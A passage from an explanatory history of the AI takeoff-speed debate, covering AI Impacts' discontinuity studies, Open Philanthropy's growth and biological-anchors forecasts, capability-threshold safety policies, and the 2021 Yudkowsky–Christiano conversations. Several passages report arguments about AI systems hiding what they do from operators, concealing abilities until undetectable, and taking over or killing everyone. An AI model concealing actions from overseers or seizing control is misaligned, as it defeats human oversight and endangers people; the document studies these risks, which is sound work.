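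They can also disagree about which trend to use. AI Impacts examined two trends in AI, the strength of chess programs and accuracy at labelling pictures, and found no discontinuity of even ten years in either. The picture-labelling data included the result of AlexNet, the neural network that convinced many researchers in 2012 that deep learning worked. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the trend consisted of two years of results from one competition. The test could hardly detect AlexNet's most important effect, which was that its methods went on to transform the rest of the field.

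Measuring jumps in years also makes them look smaller in fast-moving fields. A commenter on Sempere's article imagined a secret American AI project costing about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used in AI had been growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold leap would have put the project just under four years ahead. The leap wouldn't have counted as even a moderate discontinuity, though it could easily have given the project's owner a decisive strategic advantage.

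Some critics thought the approach relied too much on hindsight. Someone who already knows how a technology turned out can usually find a measure on which it progressed smoothly. One reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. Yudkowsky made a similar objection during the 2021 debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The objection is weaker against AI Impacts' count than against looser claims that everything is continuous, since the group found jumps and published its rules for measuring them. It is much stronger against using the count to predict AI, which requires choosing the right measure in advance.

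A critic of Korzekwa's article argued for studying the underlying science instead. In the early twentieth century, physicists could have used the measured masses of uranium and the lighter atoms it splits into to estimate how much energy a nuclear weapon could release, which they could not have done from the history of gunpowder and TNT. The critic's advice is good where the science exists, but AI researchers had no comparable way to calculate how much more capable the next new design would be.

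## 2016–2022: Open Philanthropy's forecasting reports

AI Impacts' case studies gave forecasters a rough idea of how often technologies improve abruptly. Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on AI risk, so it also wanted to know when AI might transform the world and how fast the economy could then grow. Its staff first discussed these questions with researchers and later built models to answer them.

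### Defining AI by its effects

Open Philanthropy's starting point was the concept of transformative AI, which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would probably qualify if it could do the jobs that accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016, at about the same cost as people. A system that was excellent at designing experiments but bad at most other things might also qualify if it sped up science enough.

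Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He gave little weight to surveys of experts, who seemed to answer without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were early in their research careers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI couldn't yet reproduce, and it wasn't clear that the list was long. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three similarly general breakthroughs would be enough.

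The definition allows for either gradual or sudden progress. A decade of steady growth in the AI industry could meet it, and so could one machine that took over within a week. Karnofsky also considered it an open question whether AI would advance through a few broad breakthroughs or many specialised ones, a question that had divided Yudkowsky and Hanson.

### Growth that speeds itself up

If transformative AI means another industrial revolution, the history of economic growth might show how plausible one is. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) looked for a mathematical pattern in world output since 10,000 BC. Output in 10,000 BC was about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, from 4 million people living on $400 each. By 2019 it was about $74 trillion. On average, the larger the economy became, the faster it grew in percentage terms. Growth follows this pattern if output *y*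 obeys *dy/dt* = *y*^*p* with *p* above 1, in which case *y* reaches infinity in a finite time.

Roodman illustrated the cause of accelerating growth with a simple economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If people double everything except technology, output doubles, as if they had built a second copy of the economy. If they double technology too, output quadruples. With four times as much to reinvest, they can then add 4 units to each input instead of 1, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Technology drives the acceleration because everyone can use the same idea at once. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich a society becomes.

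Roodman added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to the data. In the median case, output became infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. He didn't take this literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half. Roodman thought that such models stop being accurate when growth becomes extreme, partly because new ideas take time to spread. He still considered some kind of economic explosion possible, with AI as its most plausible cause. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the model's explosion ended in a collapse.

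Roodman built smooth progress into this model. Innovation happens in infinitely many tiny steps, and farming and industry are only small variations on one long curve. Hanson, whose work influenced Roodman, had seen the same history as a series of separate growth modes. Roodman's own test partly supports Hanson's view. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though the data used to fit the model then included the earlier acceleration. A smooth curve fits twelve thousand years of growth well but underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution, the event most like the one forecasters care about.

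Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether economics gives good reasons to rule out growth above 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, by 2100. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then people in richer societies began having fewer children, which ended this feedback loop, and growth in output per person settled at about 2% a year in the leading economies. If AI could replace people in both production and research, societies could again turn extra output into extra researchers, this time by building more AI systems.

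The economists in the best survey Davidson could find did not expect explosive growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI. Davidson found some other objections partly convincing, such as the possibility that a few tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that the same was true of stagnation, because new ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly.

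Davidson's argument allows growth to reach 30% a year gradually, after years at 10% and 20%, or all at once. Christiano had predicted more specifically that output would double over four years, at about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Davidson gave reasons to think that explosive growth is possible, but not that a slower stage would come first and last long enough to serve as a warning.

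### Biological anchors

Davidson was partly checking the work of a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report estimated about a 50% probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2050, and about 80% by 2100. She used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year.

Cotra's model calculates when somebody could afford to train such an AI using methods like those of 2020. The date depends on how much computation the training would take. There was no direct evidence of this, so she took a range of guesses, which she called anchors, from biology.

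| Anchor | What the estimate is based on |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs while growing up |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized neural network on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years |
| Genome | Training a network that computes as fast as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes |
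| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution |

Cotra gave the three horizon anchors 65% of the weight and the other three 25%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

The horizon matters because a model learns more slowly when it has to work for longer before getting feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that is learning to run a research project might get none for weeks. Yudkowsky later quoted round figures for the brain-sized network of 10^16 operations a second and 10^13 training examples. With those figures, training requires 10^29 operations if each example takes one second and about 10^34 if each takes a day.

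Cotra then estimated how quickly developers could reach these amounts:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Spending is what a developer will pay for its largest training run. Operations per dollar rise as hardware gets cheaper. Efficiency starts at 1 in 2020 and rises as algorithms improve. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year effective compute passes the requirement. Because the anchors give a range of requirements, the result is a probability for each year.

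OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. A requirement of 10^34, for example, is a hundred billion times larger. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would close the gap in about 20 years. Her full model gives a later median, because some anchors are much higher and spending on a single training run can't outgrow the economy forever. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

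Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI about ten years earlier, to 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She expected it sooner because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, she saw more chance that training on tasks with quick feedback would be enough, and she had set a lower bar for what counted as transformative. She saw the size of the necessary investment and the possibility of regulation as reasons to expect it later.

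Cotra's model assumes that hardware prices, spending and algorithms follow steady curves, though she also considered breakthroughs that could make an otherwise impossible training run feasible. The model makes no such assumption about what AI can do at each level of compute. Each larger system might automate a few more jobs, or AI might remain unimpressive until one training run produced a system that could take over the world. Anyone who uses the report as evidence for a slow takeoff must also assume that useful abilities rise about as steadily as compute. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model addressed what happens as AI gradually automates work.

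### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Karnofsky summarised the report for a general audience in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and called it the forecast he found most informative. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued through an invented dialogue with Open Philanthropy that such estimates are of very little use for predicting when AGI will arrive. The human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

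He also expected researchers to find new methods that use computation in ways the model doesn't describe. Anyone forecasting from the methods of 2007, for example, would have missed deep learning. That year's winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 different models. Its makers had no standard way to get better results by putting more computing power into a single model.

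Yudkowsky tested this objection against the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. If that had always been true, someone in 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because networks with many layers barely worked in 2006. He added that forecasters tend to place strong AI about thirty years away, the same distance as Cotra's median.

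Cotra debated Yudkowsky in the MIRI conversations of the same period, and Karnofsky wrote a reply to the dialogue. He pointed out that the report's argument doesn't depend on deep learning remaining the best method. The report estimates when one expensive route will become affordable, and by then somebody may have found a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore valued it as a loose upper limit on the wait for AI. If people can use computation at least as well as evolution did, being able to afford as much computation as evolution used should make a very long wait less likely. He accepted that the report gave people who expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

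This answers the charge that Cotra had ignored new methods, but it is a weaker defence of her median, because she had offered that date as a rough central estimate and a correct upper limit can still be decades too late. The upper limit is also open to doubt. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would require simulating the animals' environment as well as their brains, which would take more computation. Yudkowsky conceded in the dialogue that he couldn't call the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late on the same grounds. He kept the first criticism and said that his belief in earlier dates came from his own model.

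Later data support parts of both positions. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made it about three times as productive each year. Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth from compute and algorithms together. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

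Cotra's main evidence for how fast algorithms improve came from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet work on that task directly. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, and matching AlexNet was easy compared with advancing the frontier of AI.

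At the observed rate, developers would close the hundred-billion-fold gap in about 11 years instead of 20. A 2025 recalculation of Davidson's later model with updated figures gave a date of about 2030. Cotra's method was therefore more informative than Yudkowsky acknowledged, although nobody has confirmed the requirement. But Yudkowsky's comparison with 2006 had challenged the input that turned out to be most wrong. His guess that the GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3 now looks wrong, even allowing for how much developers have changed their training methods.

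### Grants, staff and surveys

Open Philanthropy had enough money to change the field. In 2015 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The next year, Karnofsky announced a larger "bet" on AI than on any other cause, though not necessarily in money, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and probably provided most of the funding for AI safety, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate.

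Open Philanthropy's grants don't clearly show that it spread a view by funding the people who held it, though a funder of its size could do so. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million to MIRI, the main organization holding the sudden-takeoff view.

Its influence on research is easier to document. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets out to build on Davidson's analysis, and its acknowledgements thank him for comments and Open Philanthropy for support. A 2022 forecasting tournament with 80 experienced forecasters and 89 experts included questions on hardware prices, spending and algorithms that correspond to inputs in Cotra's model. This shows that her way of dividing up the problem was in use, but not that the forecasters agreed with her about takeoff.

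Christiano's influence on the reports is also documented. Cotra used his summary of older data as one of her two reference points when she estimated the rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson's later model measures takeoff by world output, as Christiano did, but this isn't in itself a sign of gradualism, since Hanson had used output to study growth long before Christiano's essay.

People carried ideas between organisations too. Davidson later worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and then at Forethought, a research group, according to Pethokoukis, in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*. This gave him a chance to influence officials, but it doesn't show what they came to believe. Amodei and Steinhardt were already advising Karnofsky by 2013, when all three met MIRI to discuss its strategy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.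 Karnofsky based his 2016 estimate partly on the views of Amodei and Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, so in their case the documented influence is on Open Philanthropy.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its thinking about AI. One of the two first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden leap in AI. The other went to an essay arguing that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. The judges evidently valued Pope's argument, but the contest invited disagreement, so it is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was promoting one side.

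When AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them. The researchers answered before Christiano published his essay and before Open Philanthropy produced any of these models, so their doubts about a very fast takeoff can't have come from either, even though the views agree.

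### Safety policies with thresholds

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies based on capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger protections in place before going further. Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months.

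Such a schedule relies on a form of continuity, because the test would come too late if a model could go from harmless to overwhelmingly dangerous within one fourfold increase. Anthropic set its warning level below the dangerous level to leave a margin, which helps only if progress between tests is smaller than the margin. The policies don't require a slow takeoff in calendar time, since a company can test more often when progress speeds up.

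These policies have a documented link to the gradualist camp. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, then part of a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, with developing the framework that inspired its own. Karnofsky also argued publicly for this kind of commitment in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. There is much less evidence that the forecasting reports themselves shaped the policies. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A company that expected sudden jumps could also want thresholds, with wider margins and more frequent tests.

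## 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano in the MIRI conversations

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how likely sudden leaps in AI ability are in chatroom conversations that MIRI hosted from September to November 2021. *2021 MIRI Conversations*, which Bensinger began publishing that November, presents the logs in chronological order. MIRI deliberately left them raw, so they include false starts, jokes and unanswered questions.

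The series began with Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussing how hard alignment would be. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, and on 14 September Yudkowsky typed comments into the chat as he read it. Christiano joined late that evening. Cotra took part from 20 September, and Shulman, Soares, Karnofsky and others appear in later logs. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their first exchange trying to work out each other's predictions (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky wrote that he was tired and had lost a lot of hope. Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved people like Christiano wrong without making predictions of his own.

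### World output and regulation

In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the world economy would grow by about 5% a year and then an AI would kill everyone within seconds, with no period of fast growth in between. He thought world output was a poor guide to AI because it adds up so many activities, each with its own bottlenecks, that a big improvement in one barely moves the total. But an AI that could build its own industry from scratch would avoid all these bottlenecks at once.

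Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to limit the economic effects of weaker AI. He said it already took only a day to design a vaccine but years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He also argued that perfect machine translation wouldn't give anyone the right to work abroad, and that a car that could drive itself in 99% of situations was almost worthless. Output might well double before AGI in a world that built new fenced-off cities where only such cars were allowed, but he didn't think we lived in that world.

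AI systems might also hold themselves back. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it misbehaving. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could produce a large and sudden change in behaviour.

Christiano shared some of this pessimism about institutions, but he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things. He expected growth to come from factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and data centres, and said that housing and healthcare would be slow under any view. Cotra pointed out that AI could bring huge gains in industries that face little regulation and don't deal with the public, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its own chips.

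Yudkowsky thought chip production was more relevant than total output. If computing hardware made up 2.5% of the world economy and its production quadrupled, total output would rise by less than 10%, but he thought this would start to look like part of a foom. The example helps both sides. It shows that AI could speed up its own development without waiting for housing or medical regulators, and without the four-year doubling of output that Christiano had predicted.

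### Precursors and secrets

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the idea that a slightly worse machine has a slightly smaller effect. He accepted that every technology has precursors, such as Fermi's almost complete reactor an hour before it started working. But he asked why there was no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value, and why nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that handled 10% as many transactions. AlphaGo also contained few new ideas compared with everything it borrowed from earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go.

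Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology would exist beforehand. He claimed that earlier systems would be able to do practically the same thing as the decisive one. If an AI could foom in a day, another AI years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have foomed instead.

Christiano also expected growing investment to make sudden jumps less likely. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected this to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that lone programmers had been working on, and that nobody could do the same to an industry that had already invested trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion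 in a single year.

The next day Yudkowsky answered that this assumes everyone knows where to invest. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", valuable things that people could find out but hardly anyone knows. The world might spend heavily on AI in general while neglecting the line of research that leads to AGI. Somebody could then spend $1 billion on that line before anyone else had spent $100 million. He thought technology often advances where there is too little investment for several groups to be trying the same thing.

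On 20 September, markets fell over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer. Yudkowsky, who had been reading about those troubles for weeks, asked why wise investors would make the effects of AI arrive early and smoothly if financial markets could react so late. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wilder swings around Evergrande itself. A few days of share prices are weak evidence of how investors will treat a new technology over several years.

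Christiano's own investments are a better test of how quickly competition removes a lead. He believed that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was charging about ten times what its chips cost, and that competitors would erode this margin. He therefore expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost this bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Nvidia went on to become one of the most valuable companies in the world. In this case a leader stayed ahead while the stakes grew enormously, though that doesn't refute Christiano's view of AI progress.

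When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November, Christiano agreed that his view depended on powerful AI coming from mainstream research. He expected the relevant field to be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. Major AI applications that came from clever ideas in uncrowded fields would seriously challenge his view.

A reader of that log objected that the answer depends on where someone draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but quite a few were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After any surprise, a gradualist can say that the winning method belonged to a small, neglected field. Christiano answered that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and, in an important field, attracts substantial investment well before it catches up. Observers can therefore see the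 gap in performance narrowing and test his view in advance, at least when developers publish their results. He acknowledged that outsiders may see a jump if a large private project says nothing until it has finished.

### Chess and Go

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky began their conversation of 20 and 21 September with games. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess what a graph of chess programs' strength would look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise a bit faster around Deep Blue, level off, and jump when DeepMind's programs arrived, but he had no strong opinion and couldn't remember anyone being surprised by the trend. Christiano had a list of the best programs by year, but it ended with the first versions to use neural networks, too early to show their full effect, so chess settled little between them.

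Yudkowsky had a better case with Go. Christiano first measured progress in "stones", the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and he estimated that AlphaGo Zero was five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had picked this unit after the fact because it made the record look smooth. He thought the obvious measure was Elo, a rating based on game results. Christiano pointed out that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation using Elo.

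By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so it made 16 years of progress in about five and was 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from using more hardware during games, and ratings based on a program playing against itself tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano lowered the estimate to seven to nine years to account for both, then added a note giving ten as his overall best guess. Ten years is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards.

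Yudkowsky was therefore right that computer Go performance had jumped, and by more than Christiano had first thought. But Christiano's explanation also fits, since very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. The case doesn't settle their dispute unless we can tell whether AGI research will be similarly neglected. It is also weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. Experienced forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed. He asked whether Christiano had predicted the win at the time, and Christiano offered to search his old comments.

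### Nuclear weapons and flight

Christiano felt that he was comparing AI to computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology, while Yudkowsky was comparing it to nuclear weapons. Christiano considered the bomb the outer limit of what was plausible. Even so, it came from the country that was already spending the most on weapons. The United States accounted for roughly 35% of the world's munitions spending, and the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of the world total. It then took several more years and tens of billions more dollars before the bomb offered much more destruction for the money.

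Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the atomic bomb too. He argued that someone could surely find a graph on which it looked like business as usual, such as destruction per dollar across the arms industry. AI Impacts' cost estimates come close to providing that graph. The bomb was still a large jump in power despite heavy military spending, but it gives less support to the idea of a small team coming from nowhere.

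When Yudkowsky and Christiano continued on 22 September, Bensinger asked why it should matter that most innovations start out with little impact. He argued that there might be an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power, and that whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, which the history of other inventions can't change. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied in a later conversation that nuclear weapons had relied on entirely new physics, which was a good reason to expect a jump before anyone had tested one. He didn't see anything comparable in AI.

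Yudkowsky's other favourite example was flight. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly under power at all, rather than flying 80% slower than the Flyer. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, which was why so few people had been working on aeroplanes. By the time aeroplanes were important, an industry was making them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the example favours a sudden takeoff only if the first AGI, unlike the first aeroplane, is powerful from the start.

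### Brains and cheetahs

Yudkowsky accused Christiano of explaining away human evolution, which Yudkowsky considered the best evidence. Christiano had argued in 2018 that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science. Yudkowsky answered that it hadn't selected humans for science either, but for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must improve its performance in a huge range of subjects at once, and that AI researchers might come across something similar.

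Cotra asked how much of this depended on the change being a better algorithm rather than a bigger brain. Yudkowsky said he would find AI less frightening if evolution had simply added more of the same and got predictably more intelligence, but he doubted that it had. Elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily, relative to their size, than humans could. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer connections between their brain cells, and that intelligence might not have been very useful to a dinosaur. She asked whether anyone had calculated how fast brains should have grown if size was what mattered, but Yudkowsky didn't have a calculation to show her.

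Christiano thought brain size, or changes that go along with it, explained most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. He also extrapolated from the effect of brain size on IQ among people and found that a chimpanzee should resemble a person with an IQ of about 40. Yudkowsky objected that people with such scores mostly have damaged brains rather than small ones.

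Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had given reasons to expect better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. He agreed that his model didn't require a major change at that last step in the same way, though he still expected many smaller ones. This weakens the example considerably, because if most of the important changes happened tens of millions of years earlier, evolution looks more like Christiano's picture, in which the big discoveries come while the results are still unimpressive and a long period of scaling follows.

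In November, Yudkowsky gave another version of the argument. He imagined a company, Cheetahs Inc., that invests in making animals run faster. It might copy falcons, but it would have no reason to copy humans, who are slow. Humans become the fastest animals only when they are clever enough to build vehicles, and by then they have almost taken over the world. Similarly, he argued, companies might invest heavily in profitable robots and ignore the research that leads to AGI until very late.

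Christiano accepted the analogy except for its last step. He thought the important threshold was when AI could replace the people who design robots, which might come long before it made the best robot. Evolution has no equivalent, because no engineers were designing cheetahs. He expected an early, mediocre form of AGI to be extremely valuable for speeding up research, especially AI research, and therefore to attract investment. This reply is good if mediocre AI researchers are useful. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could do such work, the world would be ending or would already have ended.

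### Smooth on which graph?

Christiano believed that extending trends had an extraordinarily good record compared with other ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything". He said that even if the world ended in three minutes, a survivor could look back and find some curve that had been smooth all along.

Yudkowsky's example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 estimated how much computing power a humanlike machine would need. If hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that level before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered the earlier date as Moravec's prediction for AI, which had failed. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the later date, which still looked reasonable. To Yudkowsky, this showed how people choose the right trend in hindsight. Moravec had been right about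 the hardware, but he couldn't predict from hardware alone when anyone would discover the algorithms.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how readers continued the argument after MIRI published the logs. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly stayed on an existing trend in how well language models predict the next word in a standard set of texts. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that nobody could tell from this score which abilities would appear at which level, for example that a model would be largely useless at 0.90 and another useful at 0.80. Yudkowsky called it a "shell game" to point to smooth progress on a measure nobody cares about and then promise smooth progress in the abilities people do care about.

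Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about those too, including how much people would pay for AI, which jobs it would do and how well it would score on any test. He said Yudkowsky should suggest other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. The complaint about hindsight is fair when somebody explains AlphaGo in 2021, but it doesn't apply to a forecast made beforehand. Yudkowsky mostly declined to offer competing forecasts, because he expected most trends to continue in the near future and couldn't say which ones would break. His position is consistent, but it leaves him little basis for claiming a better record. The two eventually agreed on a bet about AI and mathematics.

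They had more success describing what would surprise each of them. Yudkowsky said that if individual AGI projects started to cost more than $50 billion, an observer should suspect that Christiano was right. Christiano guessed that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very clever but added little economic value, or if a new design suddenly performed much better than the trend for models of its size.

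### Alexander's reading

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate for a wider audience in 2022. He treated regulation and AI that hides its abilities as side issues, and gave more weight to whether intelligence itself improves in jumps. Christiano persuaded him not to rely much on the comparison with chimpanzees. Alexander also thought Yudkowsky had to assume an odd pattern of progress, in which AI helps a little with research, better technology then brings no further benefit for a long way, and then superintelligence arrives. He wanted specific evidence for such a gap.

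In the logs, Yudkowsky is less definite than this. He allowed for a strange period of three months or two years with "half-genius systems running around", and he presented his more detailed stories as possibilities that Christiano's essay hadn't ruled out. Alexander's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because Yudkowsky was very confident that output wouldn't double over four years first. MIRI's own summary similarly simplifies Christiano's view, describing him as believing that GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling. In the conversation, Christiano called GPT-3 "really dumb" and expected developers to keep changing its design and perhaps its training goal.

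Alexander declared the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition had fallen by about 4% after the debate but was still 69%. In a survey of readers, the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). Alexander described the two results as similar, but the median reader in the survey had ended up on Yudkowsky's side. In a comment on the last log, Christiano kept to his 2018 estimate of about 30% for a fast takeoff and gave something like Yudkowsky's world a probability of 10–20%.

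### The remaining disagreement

Cotra did the most to narrow the dispute. She pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't obviously expect the technology to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from below human level to far above it in two hours if this happened in the middle of a foom, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expected it to take roughly a couple of years.

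Christiano ruled out a two-hour foom, because an AI that could foom in two hours would come after one that could foom in two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but not that the slower AI would clearly come more than two years earlier, as it would have to in order to finish first.

Christiano pictured a graph of how long the best AI of each year would take to foom without human help. He guessed that this time would halve every year. At that rate, the time would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and an AI that needed two years would have finished long before then. Cotra asked where the graph started. Everyone agreed that GPT-3 would never foom, however long it ran, so the time had to go from infinite to finite at some point. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to something short, while Christiano expected it to start very long and then shrink.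 Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

If AI at first needs a long time to double its own ability, people will still be improving AI faster than it can improve itself, and the first self-improving systems won't change much. In Christiano's simplest model, AI output doubles once a year while people do the research. AI takes over the research when it can do it just as fast as they can, and the next doublings take six months, then three months, and so on. This was the most extreme takeoff he found plausible, and he thought it unlikely. He asked why AI would overtake people only when it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it needed a year.

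Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 lacked some core of general intelligence, and that supplying it would take a major new design. Christiano didn't think such a core existed. They tried to turn this disagreement into a prediction by listing possible changes to the design, which Yudkowsky sorted into large and small. By his standards, researchers were already making more than one large change a year, so new designs alone couldn't distinguish the two views. Christiano then asked whether such changes would keep models on the existing trend, perhaps cutting the computing power needed by as much as a hundredfold, or make them radically better.

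In November Yudkowsky compared the takeoff he expected to adding a missing gear to a machine. The machine might start slowly, with people still pushing it along, and then speed up quickly. He contrasted this with turning up a dial by 50% so that everything happens 50% faster every year. By then both men accepted that takeoff might start slowly. They still disagreed about whether the first AI able to improve itself without help would be slower at it than human researchers for years, or would overtake them almost as soon as it worked.

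## 2021–2025: Bets on the disagreement

Yudkowsky and Christiano had each described what evidence would change their minds, but most of it was many years away. They struggled to find an earlier test because they disagreed mainly about the last stage before overwhelmingly powerful AI. Yudkowsky wrote that until then, both men would probably forecast by extending current trends in a straight line.

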